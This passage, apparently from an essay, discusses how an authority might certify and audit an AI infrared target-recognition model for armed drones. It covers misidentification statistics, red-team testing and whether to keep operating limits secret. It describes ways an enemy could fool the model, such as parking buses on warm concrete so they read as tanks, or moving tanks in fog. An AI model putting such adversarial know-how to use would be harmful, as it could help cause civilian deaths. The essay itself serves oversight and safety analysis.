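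Auditors could supply the evidence by checking labels against later drone footage. Suppose they can identify 200 non-targets a month in approved conditions. At a misidentification rate of 1 percent, they would expect 2 false labels. If the authority suspended approval after 6 or more in a month, it would suspend a model whose rate was still 1 percent in about 2 percent of months. If the rate had risen to 5 percent, the authority would have about a 93 percent chance of suspending approval within a month. Auditors might still miss a new problem that affected only one road or one type of truck, because it would add too few errors to the total.

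The authority would have to start new tests well before the old approval expired. Otherwise a unit could lose the label during a battle because of an administrative delay, and its commander would have good reason to ignore the next expiry date.

### An enemy who adapts

An enemy who notices what confuses the infrared model will try to produce more of it, so an error rate measured on ordinary traffic can become badly out of date. Aircraft limits differ in this respect, since freezing drizzle did not become more common in response to the 1994 ATR 72 crash.

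When an enemy can choose the conditions, the highest misidentification rate matters more than the average. In the cell that included the depot, the average was only about 2 percent because few buses stood on warm concrete. In peacetime, weather and drivers determine how many do. An enemy who wanted to cause an atrocity and blame the other side could raise the rate to 20 percent by sending refugees' buses to park there.

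More often, the enemy would only want to protect its tanks, for example by covering hot engine decks or fitting screens over tracks. That alone would not raise the misidentification rate, but the rate could rise if the developer retrained the network to recognize tanks under tarpaulins, because the network might then begin to label covered farm trailers as tanks too.

Aircraft engineers test the worst combination of known conditions, but an enemy may find one that nobody has listed. The authority could give a separate team the munition, common materials and two weeks to make the model produce false labels. If the team succeeded with a heated blanket on the first day, the authority would have reason to restrict the model. If the team failed, the authority would learn only that these people had not found a way in two weeks. It could not use that result to claim an error rate such as "below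 1 percent", because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will do.

Changing limits quickly also matters more than in civil aviation. If the enemy changes its camouflage every six weeks and the developer needs ten weeks to collect images, retrain and retest, the limits will always be based on outdated camouflage. The authority should therefore be able to tighten a limit within hours on one credible report, but relax it only after tests. The FAA made a similar distinction when it imposed the 5G limits without waiting for comments but required a modified altimeter before lifting them. Enemies could stage false reports to get the model withdrawn, so someone would have to review each emergency restriction within a few days.

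### Secrecy and the crew's need to know

Publishing an airliner's maximum speed does no harm, but the infrared model's limits would help an enemy plan. A captured page would show that the label is prohibited over snow, within 100 meters of buildings, and when reported visibility is below 2.6 kilometers. The enemy could then move its tanks in fog and park them beside barns.

The damage is bounded because operators can still attack without the label. The brigade estimates that on a foggy night operators would find 15 of 40 tanks by eye and 25 with the label, so an enemy who exploited that limit would save about 10 tanks. That is a real military loss, so commanders would be right to protect the page.

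But an enemy could discover some limits without seeing the page. Suppose the munition normally attacks on half of all days. The chance of ten foggy days passing without an attack would be only about 1 in 1,000, so an observer would soon suspect a restriction, though fog also makes ordinary flying harder. Keeping a visibility limit secret may therefore delay its discovery by only a few weeks.

The cause of an error is harder for an outsider to discover than the limit it led to, and more useful to an enemy. An observer might work out that the munition avoids towns, but not that warm concrete makes buses look like tanks. Crews need the limits but usually not the reasons for them, so the authority could keep the test results to itself and give crews a page that lists each limit with only a reference number beside it. The authority's editors could use that number to look up the reason before changing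 a limit.

Withholding the reasons for a limit also makes operators more likely to dismiss it as arbitrary, and they may fail to report a strange label if they don't know what to look for. The Roselawn crash illustrates the risk, since the NTSB originally faulted both ATR and the French authority for not passing on what they knew. Secrecy can also protect a developer from embarrassment, so auditors outside the program should see the full results.

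When secrecy and safety conflict, crews should receive every limit they have to act on, even if the enemy may read it. A limit that only the software can enforce could remain secret, but operators would still need a message that a restriction had made the label unavailable. If the enemy captures a page of the manual, the authority should assume that enemy forces will move into the prohibited conditions, and it should test the model in those conditions next.
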